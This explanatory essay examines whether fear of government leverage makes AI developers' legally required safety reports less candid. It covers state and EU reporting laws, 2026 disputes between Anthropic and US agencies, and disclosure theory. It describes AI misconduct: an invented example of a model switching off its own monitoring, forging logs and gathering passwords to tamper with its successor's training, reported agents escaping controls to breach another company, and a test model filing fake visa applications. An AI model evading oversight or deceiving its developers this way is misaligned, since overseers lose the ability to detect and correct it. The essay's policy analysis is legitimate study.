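# Does fear of government leverage make AI safety reports less candid?

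## What must AI developers report, and to whom?

Frontier developers, as the statutes call companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have legal duties to tell governments about some of those models' failures and dangers. California's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, those in New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. According to *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California trusts the companies to manage the risks and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and its law gives public bodies the means to check.

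Those public bodies belong to governments that may also buy a developer's models, investigate or sue the developer, or decide whether it can sell abroad. So before a developer files a report, it has reason to worry about how else the government might use it, and that worry could make the report less candid.

Candor is how fully, promptly and plainly authors report what they know, including unfavourable facts. State leverage is the power a government gains over a company by holding information it could use in enforcement, contracting, export control or public pressure. A chilling effect is a loss of candor caused by fear of what readers will do with a report. It does not include omissions required by a rule, such as a secrecy law that forbids a developer to write down a detail.

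### Incident reports, risk assessments and system cards

People often speak of "AI safety reports" as if they were one thing, but the laws deal with three kinds of document.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. The developer sends it to a government office in confidence, by a deadline the developer did not choose. A risk assessment estimates what could go wrong. In California, the largest developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the dangers of models they use internally. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer usually publishes it when releasing the model and has months to prepare the wording. Officials read system cards along with everyone else.

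California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. A system card that contains the required information qualifies. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

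### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

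Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. The act recognises four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
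4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

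Under these definitions, most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) fall outside the reporting duty. For example, if a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and hurts nobody, the theft is not a critical safety incident. Only the deception category can cover an event before it causes harm, and it applies only if the increase in risk was "material", which the developer is the first to judge. Legislators chose to limit the duty in this way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, lists the concessions made to opponents, including one that limited certain categories to events that actually result in harm.

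A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act does not define discovery. According to the codified section on Counsel Stack, the report need only include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

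Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The penalties are modest. Only the attorney general can sue, only a large frontier developer can be liable, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. That is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as "large". Such a fine would do little to persuade a company to report if it expected the report to lose it a government contract. The company's own staff could still come forward, since the act protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they take evidence of a serious danger or a violation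 to the attorney general or a federal authority.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead about whether it follows its own published safety framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception, another late addition, lets an engineer write down an honest early guess without fear that a later correction will turn it into a violation. But it also makes a cautious paragraph with almost no information quite easy to defend as reasonable.

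### Who else may read the filing

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through a public records request. Under the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The text does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share.

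The act does not limit what a recipient may do with a forwarded report. It also has no safe harbor, meaning a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report under stated conditions. It mentions a "chilling effect" only in relation to employees. A judge deciding whether to grant a whistleblower a temporary order must weigh the chilling effect that retaliation has on colleagues. The act has no similar provision for companies that fear their regulator.

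Two further clauses could increase the federal government's role in reporting. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state rule, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead, which would mean reporting to a federal agency first. The act also yields where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal contract to buy AI could in principle override the developer's duty to report failures to the state.

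The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly report on critical safety incidents. The statute limits that report to anonymised and aggregated information, so outsiders may learn how many incidents developers filed but will not be able to judge how frankly any developer described them.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

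| Law | In effect | Time allowed for an incident report | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |
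| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general, plus a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

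The European duties come from the AI Act, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, lists the Code's reporting deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, so a theft that California would not require a developer to report has a five-day deadline in Europe. The developer must also file an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident stays open, and a final report with an analysis of the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must prove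 compliance some other way. They may also face more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about them, so the regulator's power gives developers a reason to be open, at least on paper.

New York copied most of California's definitions but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone the deadline by never determining that an incident had occurred. New York also allows more sharing of the information it receives than California does. Its office may forward both incident reports and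 internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

One clause preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, written days after the governor first signed the bill, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) took her to be softening the threat of liability by letting companies hedge about what was in their control. This may reassure developers who are nervous about filing, but it also invites hedging that makes reports less useful.

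The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to require independent audits. The House had approved the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires incident reports to go to the attorney general and the emergency agency at the same time. The official who can sue over a filing therefore receives it directly in Illinois, whereas in California that official may come to see it but is not a direct recipient.

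These state laws have no general federal equivalent. An explainer that CNA published on 16 September 2026 found no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, states have laws on breaches of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its safety. But a company that finds something alarming in its own tests may have no duty to disclose it publicly. The explainer appeared after OpenAI's agents escaped internal controls in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Whether that event meets California's definition is disputed.

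### How a report loses candor

A developer can hold something back at several points, some of them long before anyone drafts a sentence.

- It does not investigate. California's clock starts at discovery, and the quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" the developer has made. A company that looks less has less to discover and less to summarise, although its published framework, which the law obliges a large developer to follow, limits how little it can look.
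- It investigates and then classifies the event below the threshold. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves a lot of room for this.
- It delays, for instance by treating the end of an internal review as the date of discovery.
- It files on time but vaguely. A short and plain statement can be very short.
- It omits the awkward part, such as an earlier warning that staff ignored. A redaction in a public document leaves a visible gap and a stated reason; an omission leaves no trace.
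- It routes the findings through lawyers. Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from courts and opponents. If counsel commissions the inquiry, the detail may stay in a privileged memo while the state gets the conclusion.
- It files defensively, reporting too much, or in standard cautious language, to avoid blame rather than to inform. From outside this can look like unusual openness, until an official has to find the one serious notice among forty.

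Developers break the law if they fail to report a qualifying incident or make a materially misleading statement. Most other ways of being less candid are probably lawful, or at least hard to prosecute.

### One incident, written twice

Suppose that an invented company finds that one of its models has tampered with its own monitoring. A candid report to California, filed on 5 March, might read:

> From 19 February to 2 March, an unreleased model that we use for internal coding switched off the monitoring of its own jobs and wrote false log entries to hide the gap. During that time, it collected passwords for the cluster where we train new models. An engineer noticed on 2 March. Our monitoring system had raised two alerts, on 21 and 25 February, but our staff closed both as faults. We believe this qualifies because the model deceived us, no test prompted it, and the passwords would have let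 it tamper with the training of its successor. We have checked 3 of our 14 clusters and do not know whether it did the same on the others.

The defensive version arrives on 27 March:

> On or about 12 March, after an internal review, the Company identified irregular logging activity involving a pre-release research model in a limited internal environment. The Company has remediated the condition and has found no evidence of harm to any person. Third-party software may have contributed. The Company does not concede that this event was a critical safety incident and submits this notice out of an abundance of caution. The Company maintains robust safeguards and continues to improve them.

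It would be hard to prove any sentence in the second version false. The review ended on 12 March, and counting from that day gives the company ten more days on a deadline that arguably expired on the 17th. The company has found no evidence of harm, but it has looked at only three of the fourteen clusters. The second version also leaves out the passwords, the false entries and the two dismissed alerts. An official could use the first version to warn other developers about models that forge logs and to ask about the other eleven clusters, but would not know from the second that there was anything to ask about.

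Readers can't tell from the second version whom its author feared, if anyone. A lawyer might write the same paragraph with the attorney general, a federal contracting officer or a customer's lawsuit in mind, or simply because the company's last notice looked like that. Fear of a customer's lawsuit would also be a chilling effect, but it would have nothing to do with government leverage. To distinguish the two, one has to look at who could punish the company and whether its reports change when that power does.

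## How have governments treated developers that disclosed?

In 2026 the United States government cut one AI developer off from military work, ordered it to withhold its two best models from foreigners, and opened inquiries that also reached its competitors. These actions give developers some reason to worry about sharing unflattering information with the government. But in the two harshest episodes, the government was not acting on a safety report from the developer.

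### The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

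The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government's information came from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report in which its researchers had jailbroken Fable, or found a way around its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90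 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe further. The letter came that afternoon, and by about ten in the evening users had lost access.

Anthropic had told the government a good deal beforehand, though not about this jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and that the company had said publicly at release that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. The government still issued the directive after Amazon called.

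Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

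David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave a different account. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Senior officials also called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The government may have had another motive, since Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

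If Sacks is right, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to act, and a developer that reports a flaw and pulls the model at once has little to fear. A developer that reports a flaw and honestly says it considers the flaw minor has more reason to worry. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of "dismissing" it as isolated. Yet a candid report has to include the developer's real view of how serious the problem is, even when the developer thinks it is minor.

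### Anthropic's warnings about its own model

Anthropic's disclosures probably affected how officials read Amazon's report, though they did not set off the directive. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass letting people use a cyberweapon must be serious. Fortune notes that he had earlier accused the company of fear-mongering about AI risk. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

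*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the bleakest interpretation, that the government punished Anthropic for trying to alert officials to the dangers of its models. The writer calls the whole post low-confidence, and the interpretation doesn't explain why the government waited for Amazon's call. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Anthropic's alarming descriptions of its model's capabilities gave officials reason to treat a modest bypass as a route to something dangerous. If a competitor had described a similar model in milder terms, officials might have phoned it and given it a week to fix the problem.

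This matters more for risk assessments than for incident reports, because a developer's account of what its model could do stays on file and can affect how people interpret any failure that someone else finds later.

### What Anthropic lost and what it promised

Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of general sales of Fable, and many of its own staff lost access to its best models. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos, while reserving the right to adjust the licence requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

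Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on future releases, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He kept the power to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*.

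Anthropic now has a reporting duty backed by the threat of an export ban, and it risks the ban whether or not it reports. Keeping quiet about criminal misuse of Fable would break a commitment, but reporting it could lead officials to decide that circumstances have changed. The quoted wording doesn't protect a company that reports promptly. Whether the arrangement makes Anthropic more or less candid depends on how likely it thinks the government is to find out anyway, and after June it must think that fairly likely.

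Developers also cannot predict which facts would prompt another such letter. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling an exporter that it needs a licence, often for chips bound for China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Some specialists doubt that it was lawful. The Miami Herald reported that people normally use AI models through remote access, which export control experts say the regulations do not cover.

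In a 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the standards a developer would need to know. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. The controls ended twelve days later, but published criteria would have reassured other developers more.

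The government treated OpenAI more gently the same month. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not oppose extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as Reuters quoted him. President Trump had signed an order in June inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A developer that accepts the invitation gives officials their best evidence for asking it to hold the model back. It is not publicly known whether that evidence, or something OpenAI wrote, prompted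 the request about GPT-5.6.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had already been in a fight with the Defense Department, which in February designated the company a "supply-chain risk". That label stops military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the armed forces. The Pentagon also cancelled its own contract with Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).

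The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about permitted uses. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. The government learned about the refusal because it was Anthropic's customer. No safety report played a part, so it would be a mistake to cite the episode as proof that officials punish disclosure.

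The episode shows how far the government may go against a supplier that displeases it. On 28 August a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful and permanently barred its enforcement, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for exercising its First Amendment rights. Voss notes that a second case was still pending before the appeals court in Washington, D.C. A developer punished for a candid filing could try a similar argument, but it would have to show that the filing was the reason. A report required by law is also not quite the same as a public stand on autonomous weapons. The developer would also have to survive until a court ruled, which in Anthropic's case took about six months from the designation.

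It is unclear whether the Pentagon dispute also led to the export directive. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, but Sacks said anyone who linked the two disputes was wrong. If officials targeted Anthropic because they were already angry with it, a company on good terms with Washington can be more relaxed about what it files. But it also has a reason to stay on good terms, which may be a reason to write bland reports. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic and the White House were getting on much better by September.

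### The FTC and Senate inquiries

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If so, the disclosure cannot have caused the inquiry, though the commission's staff have surely read the disclosure since.

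The Senate inquiry is more closely tied to the incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened it in September to examine OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had published a technical report on the attack by then, but Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI might have delayed the questions by saying less, but it could not have kept the attack secret.

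An inquiry hurts a company's business less than an export ban, since the company can keep selling while it answers questions. But investigators look for inconsistencies, which gives a developer reason both to withhold detail and to provide it. A frank incident report might contradict a reassuring system card, and a vague one might look like a further misrepresentation if the internal emails come out.

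### October: "not optional"

The closest thing to a clean test came in October, when Anthropic told the government about incidents that officials had not discovered themselves. In one, a model being tested filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic itself informed the department, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had created on 4 October. The task force said that notifying the government and repairing harm were "not optional", and that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. Its head Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with the affected parties and the public, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił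 fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24. The task force also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, but it named no penalty for companies that did not comply.

Anthropic told the government something embarrassing, and officials criticised it publicly. None of the coverage mentions a fine, a lost contract or a new licence requirement. That is mild compared with the events of June, and the officials' main complaint was about delay, which should encourage a company to file sooner. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and informed the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, though most of that time had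 passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A company that expects the same criticism has a reason to improve its monitoring, but also a reason to be vague about when the event took place.

### Who will read the federal reports

A few days later the task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering at the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. A developer that has or wants a defence contract will notice that its incident reports may pass through the department that awards those contracts. This doesn't mean that Michael will use the reports in procurement, and somebody who understands the technology has to design the process.

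The day after Michael's appointment, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition does not require harm to outsiders, so it covers many events that California's law leaves out. The practices also cover near misses, and the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause.

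Developers can share the results with two security bodies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which wrote the June letter to Anthropic. Hoefer favours incident reporting but warns that a report stating what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

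Officials did little that month to ease the worry. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, said the task force would coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce existing laws, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts quoted in that article doubt that product liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models well. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies" to vouch for their own work. If officials do verify companies' claims independently, companies gain less by hiding things.

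In an interview on 17 October, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible if their products hack websites. He also asked for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with industry, and the task force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Companies may want to know the consequences of disclosure before they speak candidly, as people usually do with police.

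### November: a promise of leniency

By mid-November the task force seems to have accepted that fear was a problem. At a closed meeting, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. They reportedly said that existing standards for regulatory action might discourage information sharing.

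Emergent's account deserves some caution because Emergent sells software, is not a major news outlet, and dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, which was a Saturday. If the account is right, the officials gave agencies advice, and each agency still has to decide what to do with it. The advice would not bind a state attorney general or a customer who sues. "Regulatory liability" may not cover export licences or purchasing decisions either, since Commerce can require a licence without finding a company liable for anything. Still, the officials apparently told one another that their powers might make companies less candid, even though they had strong reason to deny it.

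### Which powers a developer could connect to its filings

All these cases come from one government in one year, and Anthropic was the developer affected in most of them. They are too few to establish how officials generally treat candid developers, but enough to identify which fears would be reasonable.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic within a day of receiving information about a flaw. It had published no criteria for doing so and gave the company no detailed explanation. To stay free of the controls, Anthropic must now keep its promise to report malicious activity. The information came from Amazon in June, but a developer has no reason to expect that officials would have reacted more calmly if it had reported the same facts itself, unless it had also offered to withdraw the model. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, so a report filed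 with the state could also reach Commerce.

Investigations are a more likely but less damaging consequence. Kupor has named the agencies he plans to involve. A candid report would give them the dates and the names of the people who knew, and a sensible developer would recognize that risk.

The effect of disclosure on government contracts is harder to judge. The Pentagon has dropped a supplier and tried to stop its contractors from using the supplier's technology, but it did so over terms of use. OpenAI published several unflattering findings about its models in September, and Mother Jones still described it that month as holding a defence contract worth up to $200 million. A developer might reasonably fear losing a sale over a bad report, as it might with any customer, but there is no public case from 2026 of the government cancelling a contract because of one.

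Fines should worry developers least. California's are small, and a developer can avoid them by filing a report that does not mislead. The October statement contained no federal fine. If developers do write guarded reports, they are more likely to be worried about an official who can close a market within hours.

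## What does theory predict when the reader of a report can punish its author?

A developer that fears how officials will react to a report must also consider how they will react to silence. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for salesmen, polluters and lawbreakers. Only some of their models predict that fear makes reports less candid. In the oldest, punishing bad news does not make reports less candid, because the reader treats silence as worse. In later models, the effect depends on what the reader can check, how likely the reader is to learn the bad news anyway, and whether the author looked for it in the first place.

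### Silence as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does and who earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can conceal any fact but cannot misstate one, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom showed that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the buyer's decision. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument, which economists now call unravelling.

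Suppose every developer has found a flaw in its model, and the flaws range evenly in severity from 0 to 100. An official responds in proportion to how severe she thinks a flaw is. If nobody discloses anything, she assumes the average, 50. Every developer with a flaw milder than 50 would then do better to disclose it. Once they do, the remaining flaws are between 50 and 100, so she assumes 75. Now the developers between 50 and 75 want to disclose, which raises her assumption to 87.5. This continues until only the worst flaw is left, and she treats silence as a 100. Milgrom, whose model has a buyer in the official's place, called this attitude "extreme skepticism".

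His proof is shorter than this chain of steps. The salesman can always reveal the exact facts, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the facts would. But a buyer who understands his motives is right on average, so if vague reports never leave her opinion too low, they never leave it too high either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by being vague.

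A harsher official does not change this. If she doubles her response to every flaw, she also doubles her response to silence, and developers disclose exactly as before. A government could therefore use what it learned as severely as it liked and still learn everything. This is the best theoretical argument that state leverage need not cause a chilling effect, but it assumes that nobody can lie, that disclosure has no drawback for the developer apart from the official's reaction to the news, and that the official knows the developer has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

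Unravelling also requires that the official be free to act on suspicion. A court cannot fine a developer merely for being quiet, but a contracting officer can buy from somebody else, and the Commerce Department published no criteria before it restricted Anthropic's models in June. So unravelling should work better with discretionary powers than with fines, even though developers have more reason to fear those powers.

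Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the rest are no better than the worst fact he reported, but she does not learn what they are. A small state office with little time to read a long system card is in much the same position.

### What makes silence safe

Robert Verrecchia changed the result in 1983 by assuming that disclosure itself harms the discloser, for example because competitors can use the information. Suppose a developer loses 10 points by disclosing a flaw, on top of the flaw's severity. A developer with a flaw of 80 then loses 90 if it discloses. If every developer with a worse flaw stays silent, the official assumes a severity of 90 for any silent developer. The developer at 80 therefore loses 90 either way, and those with worse flaws do better by staying silent. If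 disclosing loses a developer 25 points instead, half of all developers stay silent, and at 50 points none gains by disclosing.

State leverage can impose this kind of burden. When a developer explains a minor flaw, it may have to hand over dates, logs and the names of staff, which officials can use in a later dispute about something else. The developer bears that burden however mild the flaw is. So a state may still get full disclosure if it reacts strongly to severe flaws, but it will not if it makes any disclosure burdensome.

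Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that the reader knows whether the author has information. Suppose a quarter of developers never tested for the flaw, and that their models are no better or worse than the rest. The official cannot tell them from developers that are hiding a flaw. She ends up assuming a severity of 67 for any silent developer, so developers with milder flaws disclose them and those with worse flaws do not. Half of the silent developers never tested, and their average severity is 50. The other half are hiding flaws that average 83, which brings the average for the whole silent group to 67.

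A developer with a flaw of 95 is therefore treated as a 67, while a developer that never tested gets more suspicion than it deserves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, use the same mechanism to explain why companies can keep quiet about dangerous products even though customers draw a bad inference from the silence. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a company knows nothing. A government, however, can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Developers may fear those powers, but the powers also make it harder to pass off concealment as ignorance.

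Dye's argument applies to some AI documents more than others. Readers expect a system card to cover certain tests, and they notice when a familiar one is missing. But an official in California may not know which tests a developer ran on a model used only inside the company, so silence about that model is much safer for the developer.

Punishing silence can also change what readers infer from it. In *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), a company risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose unfavourable information, and this risk crowds out disclosure of good news. If investors expect companies to disclose bad news promptly, they can take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a company has less reason to pay the cost of telling them so. Marinovic and Varas find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. For AI, this would mean that officials could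 be reassured by a developer's silence only if they had good grounds to think that hiding an incident was dangerous for the developer.

### Why reports become vague

Grossman and Milgrom assume that authors can withhold facts but not lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second family of models, in which the reader cannot verify anything. A real incident report contains some things an official can check, such as a log file or the date of an alert, and some she cannot really check, such as "we consider this an isolated fault".

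*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models statements that nobody can verify and that carry no direct reward or penalty. In the model, a report's author reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The author does not lie, but the report is less precise than what the author knows.

Their standard example is easy to adapt. An incident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The official wants her response to match the severity. The developer wants a response weaker by a fixed amount, b, which measures the conflict of interest between them. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual response and the one they wanted.

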